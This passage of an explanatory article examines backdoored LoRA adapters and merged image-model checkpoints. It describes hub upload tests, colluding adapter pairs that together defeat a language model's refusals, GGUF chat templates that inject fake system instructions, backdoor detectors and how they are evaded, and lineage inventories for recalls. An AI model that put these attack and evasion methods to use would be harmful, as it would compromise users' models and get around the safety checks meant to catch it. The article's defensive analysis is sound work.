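Chen and colleagues also imitated a chain of remixes, in which each person merges the previous result with another harmless LoRA. The logo and the phishing address still appeared in every triggered image after five merges, which they describe as spreading like a virus. This result is hard to reconcile with real dilution. If each merge had been a half-and-half average, only 1/32 of the poisoned change would have remained after five, and the line-art backdoors had nearly vanished at one half. "Equal merge ratio" more likely meant adding each adapter at equal strength,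 which leaves the poisoned change whole. The result is therefore a fair warning about stacking adapters, but much weaker evidence about repeated averaging.

Changing the base model made little difference. On Civitai, adapters poisoned on DreamShaper worked 94% to 100% of the time on three other checkpoints. On Liblib, a Chinese hub, the rates were between 83% and 100%. All of these checkpoints belong to the Stable Diffusion v1.5 family, so the test doesn't cover the SDXL derivatives that many people now use.

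### What the hub tests established

Chen and colleagues ran the Civitai and Liblib tests on the sites' own image generators. They uploaded poisoned adapters, which passed the upload checks, and generated 100 images for each setting. They kept the adapters private and deleted them afterwards. They tried only the logo and phishing versions because the other two would have broken the sites' rules.

This is good evidence that neither site looked for backdoors in the weights at upload. It can't show how long a public adapter would stay up, since nobody else could use these files or report them. Chen and colleagues accept that a later scan or a user's complaint might have caught them. Both sites acknowledged the findings but gave no detailed plans for fixing the problem.

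They also report that lookalikes of popular LoRAs gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours, which supports the claim that a copy can attract users quickly. The example they show is a harmless adapter, and no real user received a backdoor.

A poisoned copy of an adapter could probably compete with the original on image quality. In blind comparisons, people preferred the poisoned version's images 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the adapter.

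### How two harmless additions can interact

PoisonLoRA and MasqLoRA each put the whole backdoor in one file, so a sufficiently thorough test of that file could find it. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) describes an attack on language models that gets around such single-file tests. Each adapter behaves well alone, but when a user loads a particular set together, the model stops refusing harmful requests. The user doesn't have to type anything unusual.

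LoRango, from September 2026, applies a similar attack to image models. It uses a matched pair of adapters that alter the generated image whenever both are active. Each adapter's trigger is the other adapter, so the prompt can be ordinary.

Two adapters can together cross a threshold that neither reaches alone, as in the two-weight toy model. LoRango relies on a different effect, which occurs in layers that multiply. Take a layer that computes

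$$y = v \times g$$

where $v$ and $g$ are both 0 in the clean model. One adapter raises $v$ to 1, and the output is $1 \times 0 = 0$. The other raises $g$ to 1, and the output is $0 \times 1 = 0$. With both adapters the output is $1 \times 1 = 1$. Neither change has any visible effect until the other is present.

The part of the output that exists only because of the combination is

$$I = y_{\text{both}} - y_{\text{first}} - y_{\text{second}} + y_{\text{neither}}$$

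This is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ in the toy layer, but it is always 0 in a layer that only adds.

LoRango uses layers that multiply one set of numbers by a "gate", which lets more or less of them through. One adapter adds a faint pattern to the numbers inside the network. The other adds two contributions that normally cancel out. The first adapter's pattern upsets this balance, and what remains pushes the picture towards the attacker's target. Patterns from other adapters should leave the balance almost intact, so little besides this pairing should trigger the attack.

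### LoRango's results

*LoRango* reports the following success rates. Ranges cover several adapters or several targets. The targets included changing the subject, the style, an object's material and the scene's structure.

| What the user loads | Success rate | Images per figure |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter of the pair, on v1.5 or SDXL | 2.8–4.6% | 3,000 |
| Both, on Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 97.9% | 3,000 |
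| Both, on SDXL | 98.7% | 3,000 |
| Both, with four unrelated adapters | 87–99% | 100 |
| Both, on RealVisXL | 95–100% | 100 |
| Both, on Stable Diffusion 3 | 95% | 20 |
| Both, on FLUX.1-schnell | 80% | 20 |

The attack still worked alongside the four unrelated adapters, a test that MasqLoRA's stacking experiment did not include. Backdoors that changed the style weakened most. The pair also worked without further training on RealVisXL, a community derivative of SDXL. With four pairs in circulation, mismatched adapters triggered a target in only 6 of 1,200 images.

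The results for the newer models are much less precise. FLUX's 80% is 16 pictures out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. On the older models, a test of different generation settings found that the success rate fell to 81% at 30 denoising steps, a normal number for SDXL.

*LoRango* concludes that inspecting adapters one at a time isn't enough. Its own figures suggest that such an inspection would still be worth doing. The clean versions of the adapters never produced the target, while the altered ones did so in 2.8% to 4.6% of images when loaded alone. At 2.8%, a tester who generated 100 images would have a 94% chance of getting at least one with the target:

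$$1 - 0.972^{100} \approx 0.94$$

Whether the tester would recognise it is another matter. One strange picture in 36 is nothing unusual for an image model.

### The disagreement over MasqLoRA

On SDXL, MasqLoRA's success rate was about nine points lower in *LoRango*'s tests than in its developers' tests. Both groups used the same judge, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that the prompts and targets differed, since Lyu and colleagues used a single sentence.

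MasqLoRA succeeded only 20% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% on FLUX. Even with 20 images each, these rates are clearly below LoRango's. A plausible reason is that MasqLoRA depends on changing the text encoder's output. It was designed for the one encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the two in SDXL, but Stable Diffusion 3 has three. If an altered encoder's output represents a cat while an unaltered one's still represents a car, the denoiser gets conflicting inputs.

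Newer models may still be vulnerable to single-adapter backdoors, because an attacker targeting FLUX users would adapt the method to FLUX.

### How many combinations there are to test

A hub with $n$ adapters has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs. For 1,000 adapters, that is 499,500. If testing a pair took ten pictures at five seconds each, one graphics card would need 289 days. A hundred cards could finish in about three days, so a collection of this size is manageable for a company. With 100,000 adapters there are about five billion pairs, and the same test would take one card nearly 8,000 years. Civitai's members train far more than 100,000 adapters every month. Ding calls exhaustive checking of combinations computationally intractable, and for a whole hub this is right.

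Testers could reduce the work by skipping most pairs, because adapters for SDXL and FLUX don't fit the same model and many others have hardly any users. They could also load several adapters at once. Six adapters contain 15 pairs, so about 33,300 batches might be enough for 1,000 adapters. LoRango's attack tolerates four unrelated adapters, which makes it more robust but also means that testers should still be able to detect the pair in a batch of six. However, loading six adapters would lower image quality and make it harder to tell a backdoor from interference between adapters.

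None of this would be enough if a backdoor required three adapters to be present. A thousand adapters form more than 166 million groups of three. No published image attack needs three, but the multiplication argument does not rule out one that does.

Individual users have a much easier task. Someone with a dozen adapters has 66 pairs, and she needs to test only the combination she plans to use. She also doesn't have to guess a secret word, because nearly every picture will show the effect if the pair is active.

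### Whether anyone would load both files

An attacker who relies on a pair of adapters has to get both into the same user's program. Suppose 1% of images use one adapter and 1% use the other. If people chose adapters independently, 0.01% of images would use both, which is 5,000 a month on a site that generates 50 million.

People don't choose adapters independently. Adapter pages recommend companions, and someone who likes one LoRA often tries others by the same maker. Users of a popular checkpoint with both adapters merged into it also get the pair, without having chosen either. Apart from rounding, the merged weights are the same as if the user had loaded both files, so the backdoor should work just as well. But it would now be active all the time, and the person making the merge would probably see it in their first samples.

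The main weakness of a paired backdoor is that it activates as soon as the two adapters are used together, whereas a rare trigger word can stay unused for years. If a request for a dog keeps producing a cat, the user will decide that the adapters are incompatible and remove one, which ends the attack even though she doesn't suspect sabotage. A slight change of style or material might last longer because it looks like the normal result of combining two LoRAs.

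Attackers also have little need at present to split a backdoor across two adapters. Chen and colleagues got complete backdoors, each in a single file, past the upload checks of two hubs. Splitting becomes worthwhile only when hubs begin to test adapters individually, and the hobbyist's detail-sharpening LoRA has probably had no such test.

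## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

The watercolour hobbyist could have tested the detail-sharpening LoRA before using it. She could have scanned the file for code, measured its weights, monitored the network's internal activity while it generated an image, or generated pictures and looked at them.

| Test | What it needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the file | The file alone | Programs, suspicious instructions, data in the wrong place | Anything stored in the weights |
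| Measuring the weights | The file and comparable clean models | Weight changes of unusual size or shape | Backdoors whose changes look like ordinary training |
| Watching internal activity | The running model and a prompt containing the trigger | Abnormal processing of that prompt | Triggers nobody types, and attacks that leave a different trace |
| Generating pictures | The running model, many prompts and a way to judge the results | Targets that those prompts bring up | Triggers outside the sample, and changes too slight to notice |

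### What the November 2026 scan covered

File scanning is the only one of these tests that anyone has run on a whole hub. The scan that found five malicious repositories on Hugging Face came from a project called Malspark, which published its findings on 27 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the total at 3,273,389 public model repositories. Of these, 226,310 held files in GGUF, the compressed format in which the attackers had hidden their program. (Faisal credits a researcher called Root0ne and *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* credits Düzgün, presumably the same person.)

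Malspark also released its scanner, gguf-radar, which makes two checks without running the model. It looks for extra data after the last block of weights, where programs that load GGUF files never read. It also reads the chat template, a short program that formats each conversation before a language model receives it. 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the tool can check the start and end of a file remotely, so the user doesn't have to download several gigabytes. Remote checking probably explains how one project could cover 2.56 petabytes of GGUF files.

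Three of the five repositories had something very like a backdoor. Their templates inserted a fake system instruction whenever the user's message contained a phrase such as "What is". The scanner could find this because the condition was written in readable text, but a backdoor in an image model's weights contains no such text.

The scan's results also apply only to the files as they were that day. One account uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November and rewrote their templates on the 26th, so a template check on the 25th would have missed the command that launched the hidden program.

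The scan did not test any model's image output. Malspark found this kind of tampering in five of 3.27 million repositories, but that figure can't be used to estimate how many models have backdoors. Both of gguf-radar's checks are for GGUF files, which were in about 7% of the repositories, while most image LoRAs are safetensors files. According to a Spectrum Security analysis reported by 黃, safetensors doesn't allow extra data at the end of a file, although an attacker can still tamper with the separate settings files. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, another 2026 study of GGUF templates, explicitly excludes threats in weights and training data.

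Scanners can miss malicious code too. The two models with broken pickle files that got past Hugging Face's scanner had apparently been online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Hugging Face then improved the scanner. Even a correct warning may not protect users. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository of LoRA files that anyone could still download after the hub had flagged them as unsafe. When Ali loaded the files in a controlled environment, they ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted an outside server.

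### T2IShield and the attention maps

A tester usually has to run the model to find a backdoor in its weights. Several detectors analyse the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which produce a map for each word in the prompt showing which areas of the picture it influences. For "a dog on a beach", the map for "dog" should be strongest where the dog is, and the map for "beach" strongest around the dog.

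Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, found that a trigger disturbs this pattern by making the other words' maps resemble its own, an effect they call assimilation. Their explanation is that the trigger must suppress the other words to make the model produce the trigger's picture.

T2IShield's simpler test averages each word's map over 50 denoising steps. It then calculates the average of all the words' maps, $\bar M$, and measures how far each map $M^{(i)}$ is from it:

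$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\right\rVert_F$$

$L$ is the number of words or word pieces in the prompt. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which squares the difference at every point of the map, adds the squares and takes the square root. If all the maps were identical, $F$ would be zero. The test flags a prompt when $F$ falls below a threshold.

A more detailed version measures how the maps vary together. It compresses them, computes their covariance matrix and passes the matrix to a classifier trained on normal and triggered prompts. Wang and colleagues fitted both tests with 3,000 normal prompts written by real users and 3,000 containing triggers from two attacks, Rickrolling the Artist and VillanDiffusion.

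They report an F1 score of 88.9%. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that really contain a trigger, with recall $R$, the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A score of 88.9% may mean many false alarms. Suppose precision and recall are both 88.9% in a test where half the prompts contain a trigger. The detector then wrongly flags 11.1% of normal prompts. If a public service received a million prompts, and 100 of them contained a trigger, the detector would catch about 89 of those 100 and raise about 111,000 false alarms.

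T2IShield looks for the trigger in a suspicious prompt by splitting the prompt in half, generating a picture from each half and checking whether either resembles the original picture. It keeps halving the part that does until only the trigger is left. If neither half gives a similar picture, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. The search had an F1 score of 86.4%, and once it had found the triggers, editing the model disabled 99% of the poisoned prompts. The search relies on the trigger producing much the same picture on its own, so it would probably fail if the trigger were a sentence structure, because splitting the prompt would break that structure.

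T2IShield tests prompts, which is the larger difficulty for someone choosing a model to download. If the hobbyist runs it on a backdoored model with ordinary landscape prompts, the attention maps will look normal because those prompts don't trigger the backdoor. The method suits a company that runs a model for the public and wants to check each incoming prompt.

### DAA and attention over time

The same group later argued that averaging the attention maps over all the denoising steps discards useful information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at how the maps change from step to step in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, DAA, focuses on the marker that the text encoder adds to the end of every prompt, which summarises the whole prompt.

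With a normal prompt, they suggest, the denoiser's attention gradually moves from this summary to the important words, so the end marker's map changes faster than the others. With a triggered prompt it changes more slowly. The simpler version of the method, DAA-I, measures the change in each map between one step and the next,

$$\Delta_i^{\,j} = \left\lVert M_i^{\,j+1}-M_i^{\,j}\right\rVert_F$$

and adds up the difference between the end marker and the average of the other tokens over a few steps:

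$$S = \sum_j \left(\Delta_{\text{end}}^{\,j} - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\neq\text{end}}\Delta_i^{\,j}\right)$$

Suppose, for example, that the other maps change by an average of 0.5 per step. If the end marker's map changes by 0.8 in a step, that step adds 0.3 to the score, while a change of 0.4 subtracts 0.1. In a comparison of 5,700 normal and 5,700 triggered prompts, most normal prompts scored above zero and most triggered prompts scored below zero.

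The other version, DAA-S, also models how the maps influence one another. It is slower, but Wang and colleagues found it more effective. Across five attacks, including EvilEdit and BadT2I, their method had an average F1 score of 79.49%. The best earlier result was 41.52%, far below the 88.9% that T2IShield had reported on two attacks a year before.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a more suspicious score than a random normal one, so 50% is guessing. DAA's AUC was 87.67% and the best earlier figure was 79.99%, a much smaller gap than for F1. Older detectors could apparently still rank many prompts correctly, and part of their problem was that a threshold chosen for one attack was wrong for another.

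Wang and colleagues also discuss UFID, a detector that generates pictures from several variations of a prompt. If the pictures stay nearly the same while the wording changes, a trigger may be controlling them. Wang and colleagues say that UFID, like T2IShield, fails on newer attacks that leave a less obvious trace. Another defence makes small changes to the characters or words of every prompt. It is good at disabling triggers but poor at detecting them.

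### Why the scores fell against Hydra

The Hydra attack, which puts many backdoors into one model, was a harder test for both detectors. Wang and colleagues, who developed Hydra but not the detectors, ran T2IShield and DAA with their default settings. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for prompts from three datasets.

| Detector | LAION | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simpler test | 8.2 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
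| T2IShield, covariance test | 16.6 | 21.9 | 32.1 |
| DAA-I | 30.8 | 31.5 | 66.2 |
| DAA-S | 20.4 | 21.9 | 46.4 |

Even an F1 of 66.2% is slightly lower than a detector would score by flagging every prompt, if half the test prompts contained a trigger. That detector would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. On the same assumption, T2IShield's simpler test, with an F1 of 8.2%, caught fewer than one triggered prompt in ten, however many false alarms it raised. DAA-S, the better version in its developers' tests, did worse than DAA-I on all three datasets.

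T2IShield may have done so badly because of how Hydra works. In the two attacks used to fit T2IShield, the trigger determines the whole picture. A Hydra trigger changes one thing, such as sunglasses into a sandwich, and leaves the rest of the scene largely as the user described it. The other words in the prompt still affect the image, so their attention maps are less likely to assimilate. DAA may fail for a similar reason, since attention can still move to those words at a normal pace.

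The thresholds are another likely cause. Hydra's developers trained both the text encoder and the denoiser, which may have changed the attention maps for normal prompts as well. New thresholds might have raised the scores, but setting them requires examples of triggered prompts, which a user wouldn't have. Hydra's developers also had an interest in showing that detectors miss their attack. BackdoorDM, a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, is designed to run attacks and defences under the same conditions, which would make such results easier to trust.

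An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade a known detector. The invisible backdoor that uses sentence structure as its trigger was given extra training to hide the traces that detectors looked for. T2IShield and DAA both analyse the cross-attention layers of a U-Net, so someone would have to adapt them to test FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Testers can also search for the trigger instead of waiting for somebody to type it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* traces this idea to Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that looks for a change to the input that would set off a backdoor. If testers could do this reliably, they could judge a model before using it.

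For diffusion models, the best-known methods are Elijah, which An and colleagues published in 2023, and TERD, which Mo and colleagues published in 2024. Both were designed for triggers in the starting noise, like BadDiffusion's. Adding such a trigger to the noise shifts the noise that the denoiser predicts in a consistent direction. Elijah starts with a random pattern $\tau$ and adjusts it until the average shift matches the pattern itself:

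$$\min_\tau \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\epsilon_\theta(z+\tau,\,T)\big] - \lambda\tau \,\right\rVert$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction at the noisiest step $T$, and $\lambda$ is a constant. Elijah then generates pictures from noise with the pattern added. A clean model should still produce varied pictures, while a backdoored one tends to produce the same target repeatedly. TERD roughly reconstructs the pattern, refines it over several denoising steps, and then measures the difference between ordinary noise and noise containing the recovered pattern.

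These methods can search efficiently because noise consists of continuous numbers, and a small change to the pattern shows which way to adjust it next. Words can't be adjusted gradually like this, and there are too many combinations to try them all. A sabotaged Stable Diffusion checkpoint that responds to a phrase also starts from normal noise, so a search for a noise pattern would find nothing. DisDet, which inspects the starting noise, caught nearly all triggered inputs to models that take no prompt, but the *T2IShield* paper points out that it can't detect text triggers.

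### Comparing "car" with "cool car"

Lyu and colleagues propose a test for LoRA adapters that doesn't require knowing the exact trigger. Their attack, MasqLoRA, moves the text encoder's output for "cool car" away from its output for "car", and the test checks for that gap.

The tester measures the similarity of the two phrases in the base model, measures it again with the adapter loaded, and subtracts:

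$$D = \text{sim}_{\text{base}}(\text{car},\,\text{cool car}) - \text{sim}_{\text{adapted}}(\text{car},\,\text{cool car})$$

In a made-up example, the similarity is 0.90 in the base model. A clean adapter might change it to 0.88, giving $D = 0.02$, while a backdoored one might reduce it to 0.40, giving $D = 0.50$. The tester would repeat the comparison for many common words placed beside whatever the adapter is supposed to draw.

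Checking adjectives in the text encoder is fast because it doesn't require generating pictures. If each comparison took a hundredth of a second, checking 5,000 adjectives would take 50 seconds. Generating a picture for each one, at five seconds per picture, would take about seven hours.

The evidence for the method is thin. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, Lyu and colleagues compared a backdoored adapter with a harmless one and found a sharp drop in similarity at the trigger word, in both the text encoder and the denoiser. They don't propose a threshold or report a false-positive rate. A hub would need both, because harmless LoRAs often change what words mean too. The maker of a style adapter might deliberately give an ordinary word a new effect, and the audit could wrongly flag that as a backdoor.

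The method also relies on Lyu and colleagues' expectation that attackers will prefer common words to rare symbols, because people are more likely to type common words. An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden would prefer rare symbols, and a list of adjectives would not include a lookalike character or an unusual string. The audit could also miss a target close to the original meaning. An adapter that turned "cool car" into one particular brand of car would barely change the text encoder's output for that phrase. Comparing the text encoder's outputs won't reveal a backdoor that is only in the denoiser, so the tester has to make the slower comparison there too. Testing one adapter also can't rule out an effect that needs a second adapter.

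The comparison also needs a clean base, which may not be available for a merged checkpoint.

### Newer detectors and false alarms

Some of the most detailed figures on false alarms from 2026 come from tests of adapters for language models. The paper on token-level generalization tested adapters that sort prompts into harmful and harmless. Its behavioural detector puts a set of phrases in front of the prompts and counts how often each phrase changes the adapter's answer. It flags an adapter if one phrase changes the answer much more often than the others or if the average across all the phrases is high.

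The detector separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly when the phrases included some that resembled the trigger. Without such phrases, it still caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false positives. But the test included only 34 adapters. Even if half of them were clean, zero false positives among 17 would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 16%. The search for a phrase that stands out also failed completely when the trigger was made of ordinary English words.

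The paper also reports a test that doesn't run the model. It measures how much the size of the adapter's changes varies across layers. This test was also perfect on one small model, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on a larger model from the same family. The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank, so one chosen for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

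A tester can read the rank from the adapter's settings and set a different threshold for each rank. On an image hub, she would also have to allow for dozens of base models and the many training programs and styles that hobbyists use. The behavioural test was less affected by a change of base model, but it is harder to apply to pictures. A classifier gives one of two answers, so a changed answer is easy to count, but a phrase in an image prompt is supposed to change the picture, so the tester has to decide whether the change is suspicious.

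DiffSafeMerge, another defence from 2026, avoids this decision by shrinking suspicious weight changes during a merge, but it needs the parent models and a trusted base.

### What 3,000 clean pictures establish

The hobbyist will probably fall back on generating pictures and looking at them. Suppose she picks 3,000 prompts at random from a large collection written by real users, generates one picture from each and sees nothing wrong. Generating the pictures takes a little over four hours at five seconds each.

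Let $p$ be the share of prompts in that collection that would bring up the attacker's target. The chance of seeing no target in $n$ pictures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 3{,}000$ this is about 0.1%. If more than one prompt in a thousand set off the backdoor, she would probably have seen it.

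But on a site that generates 50 million images a month, 0.1% is 50,000 images. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million pictures, or 174 days on the same graphics card. The calculation also assumes she recognises every bad picture. If she notices only half of them, perhaps because the target is a small logo, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. If the trigger is a string that appears nowhere in the collection, the true value of $p$ is zero, and she could test every prompt in the collection without seeing the target. The result would be correct, but the backdoor would still work whenever somebody typed the string.

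She can improve her chances by choosing prompts more carefully. Many published backdoors work more than 90% of the time once the trigger is present, so generating one picture from each of 3,000 prompts will usually reveal more than generating 100 from each of 30. Prompts that include the adapter's advertised trigger words are worth adding, because the phishing backdoor in the oil-painting LoRA worked better when the style word was present. Generating the same pictures again with the adapter switched off would make an unexpected object easier to spot.

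Someone who uses a model only at home can reasonably test it with prompts like their own, since a trigger they never type can't spoil their pictures. Such a test isn't enough for a public image service, because anyone who knows the trigger can type it on purpose, however rare it is in ordinary prompts.

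## Inventories and lineage records for derived models

An inventory records every component in a model, with its source, digest and parents. If someone finds the backdoor in the misty-landscape adapter, anyone who has merged a LoRA of that kind into a checkpoint can use their inventory to check whether their model contains that adapter. The inventory doesn't detect backdoors.

Manufacturers call a list of a product's components a bill of materials, and the software industry borrowed the idea, as *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains. The software version is called an SBOM, and an AIBOM is an SBOM that covers AI models. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US agency wrote with partner agencies in other countries, describes how organisations use these lists. When a new flaw becomes public, they search their SBOMs for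 the affected component, which is much faster than examining every program they run.

### What the record should contain

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its own list of minimum elements for AI systems in May. The table compares what an image model's inventory needs with what the G7 list includes.

| Field | What it is for | Place in the G7 list |
|---|---|---|
| Source and commit | Finding the exact upload | Model identifier, which may be a commit hash |
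| Full digest of each file | Matching a warning to a file | Model hash value |
| Publisher | Knowing whom to contact | Model producer |
| Licence | Knowing whether a rebuilt model is legal to use | Model licence |
| Parents | Finding every descendant of a bad file | An example under "Model description" |
| Merge method and coefficients | Rebuilding the model | None |
| Adapter strengths | Rebuilding the model | None |
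| Tools used, with versions | Repeating the merge exactly | Partly, as software dependencies |
| Test results | Knowing which tests to repeat | Partly, as security metrics |

The G7 list works well for a model that one company has trained, but it doesn't mention merging. Its example of lineage is a model fine-tuned from a single predecessor. It does allow an inventory to record one component as "largely derived" from another, which would cover a merge if the inventory listed every parent.

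CISA's definition of a dependency fits merges less well, because it covers components that are "necessary for the operation" of another, and a merged checkpoint still runs after its parents have been deleted. A merge copies weights much as a programmer pastes in code from another project, a case the same document covers in a footnote. The footnote advises programmers to track the borrowed code as a dependency, because a flaw in the original may also be in the copy.

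The two common file formats for these inventories are CycloneDX and SPDX. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) checked both against a list of security information about language models. SPDX 3.0 had natural places for a model's identity, licence and benchmark results, while CycloneDX 1.6 had few matching fields beyond basic identity. Neither had dedicated fields for adapters, quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) or the results of test prompts. *AIBoMGen* (2026), however, describes CycloneDX as already extended to AI components. The two papers may both be right, since a format can list a model without having fields for the details that matter here.

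A publisher can still put coefficients and adapter strengths in general-purpose notes. People could read them there, but another company's software wouldn't be able to find them.

The G7 list is voluntary, and the group warns that an inventory is not enough unless organisations connect it to tools that act on security warnings.

### A recall, worked through

Suppose a greeting-card company runs an image model called Cards on its website. The company made Cards from two checkpoints and a LoRA. The table below shows the model's record, with invented names and shortened digests.

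| Component | Source | Digest | Parents | Use in Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash, a watercolour checkpoint | Hugging Face, full commit hash | 7be1… | SDXL base 1.0 | 60% of the denoiser, plus the text encoders and decoder |
| Ink, a line-drawing checkpoint | Civitai, version 2 | d204… | An SDXL derivative; others unknown | 40% of the denoiser |
| Fine, a detail LoRA | Civitai, version 1 | 91fa… | Trained on SDXL base 1.0 | Added to the denoiser at strength 0.8 |

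The full record would also give each publisher and licence, the merging program and its version, the numerical precision, the test prompts with their results, and the digest of Cards itself. The company merged the two checkpoints into a file called Blend, then added the LoRA.

In March, a researcher reports that the denoiser in version 2 of Ink draws an advertisement when the prompt contains a rare phrase. The company searches its inventory for the file digest given in the report, then for every file that lists Ink as a parent, then for the descendants of those files.

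| File | How the company made it | Descends from Ink? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 60% Wash, 40% Ink | Yes | Rebuild without Ink |
| Cards | Blend plus Fine | Yes | Take offline, then rebuild |
| Cards-FP16 | Cards at lower precision | Yes | Delete, then convert the rebuilt Cards |
| Calendar | Half Cards, half another checkpoint | Yes, a 20% share | Take offline, then rebuild |
| Posters | Wash plus Fine | No | Keep |

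All five files have different digests, none of which resembles Ink's, so only the recorded parents link them to Ink. Calendar is the easiest to miss because its maker may never have heard of Ink. Ink's share of Calendar is only 20%, but some backdoors in image classifiers survived when the backdoored model made up 10% of a merge, so dilution is no reason to leave Calendar online.

The details can also narrow a recall. If the backdoor had been in Ink's text encoders, Cards would not have been affected, because its encoders came from Wash. If the inventory listed only "Ink, from Civitai", the company couldn't tell whether it had used the backdoored version or an earlier one.

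To rebuild, the company goes back to its stored copies of Wash and Fine, chooses a replacement for Ink or does without one, and repeats the merge. It then tests the result with the phrase from the report, which it would never have thought to try before. If its copy of Wash has gone, the recorded coefficients offer another way to recover the denoiser:

$$W_{\text{Wash}} = \frac{W_{\text{Blend}} - 0.4\,W_{\text{Ink}}}{0.6}$$

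This requires the exact version of Ink and works only for a plain weighted average. Dividing by 0.6 multiplies any rounding error in Blend by about 1.7.

The record's weak point is that it lists Ink's other parents as "unknown". CISA wants an SBOM to be complete enough that an organisation can rule out a problem if the affected component isn't listed. The company can't do that here, because if next month's report concerns another SDXL derivative, Ink may contain it. An explicit "unknown" is still better than a blank, since the company knows which files to examine more closely. CISA also asks authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding.

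### How often the parents are missing

Many published models have worse records than Ink. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face named a parent. Some of the others have no parent because they were trained from scratch, so the figure doesn't show exactly how many records are incomplete.

Estimates of how many models lack a model card vary widely. Horwitz and colleagues report more than half in one passage and more than 60% in another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on the same hub, found that 33% lack one. The studies may have taken their data at different times or counted nearly empty cards differently. A card can also describe a model at length without naming its parents.

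These figures are for Hugging Face and can't be applied to Civitai, where many merges of image models appear. Horwitz and colleagues also found merging about 35 times more common among language models than vision models. More than 96% of the vision models they analysed were one step from a foundation model, which seems inconsistent with the long chains of merges on Civitai. One likely reason is that their map depends on documented links, so it would omit a merge with no recorded parents.

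Even a correct lineage record can stop working if the parent model is deleted, because readers can no longer follow the link to it. Of 33,870 models that others named as a source, 1,612 had been deleted. The deletion of Runway's Stable Diffusion v1.5 alone left 3,038 broken references. If a record had also included the parent file's digest, readers could still have used it to identify any surviving copy.

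Collecting the same information automatically can't fill these gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated inventories from Hugging Face's own data and left missing entries blank because the gaps were part of what it measured. Hugging Face also doesn't verify what uploaders enter. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), other people discovered in 2024 that Llama3-V, a model that can interpret images, was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Users could not have learned this from Llama3-V's documentation.

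### Working out parents from the weights

When the record is missing, the weights themselves contain some evidence of a model's parents. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little, so a child remains much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. With $w_i$ and $w_j$ as the weights of two models, the distance is

$$D_{ij} = \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

A short distance suggests a family relationship but doesn't show which model came first. Two children of the same parent may also be closer to each other than to the parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) introduced an early method, MoTHer, that estimates the direction of descent from statistical properties of the weights and then finds the family tree that best fits all the distances.

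Horwitz and colleagues added information from the hub. The parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of documented parent-child pairs, so they assumed that it always is. They also assumed that exact copies and quantised versions have no children. To tell a set of siblings from successive snapshots of one training run, they checked whether the models with the most similar weights were also closest in time. They needed only a sample of 100 neurons per model rather than the complete weights.

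The table shows how often each method found the right parent, in per cent.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 2 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | 85.1 | 80.4 | 78.9 |
| MoTHer | 50.5 | 19.3 | 32.8 |
| Always guessing the model with the most children | 36.8 | 25.0 | 15.0 |

The Stable Diffusion result is the most relevant and also the best. But if each link has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting a chain of three links right is only

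$$0.85^3 \approx 0.61$$

A suggested parent is a good place to start looking, but a company in the middle of a recall would want more certainty before taking a model offline.

The upload date is also less reliable outside this test. Users re-uploaded thousands of models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them, and those copies show the date of the re-upload. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could also upload the child before its parent.

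Identifying the parents of a merged model remains largely unsolved. MoTHer assumes that each model has one parent. The newer method allows several, but Horwitz and colleagues took the parents of merges from documentation where they had it, and they describe inferring multiple parents as an open problem. Their 85.1% therefore does not show that anyone can identify the parents of an undocumented merge.

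### Reading a merge recipe back

Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, identifies a language model's parent by comparing numbers from the same positions in each model. This takes 100 to 300 megabytes of data, while a full download would take about 15 gigabytes. The program named the correct parent for all 13 models in a test and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. Both samples are small. A program that was right only 80% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 13 models.

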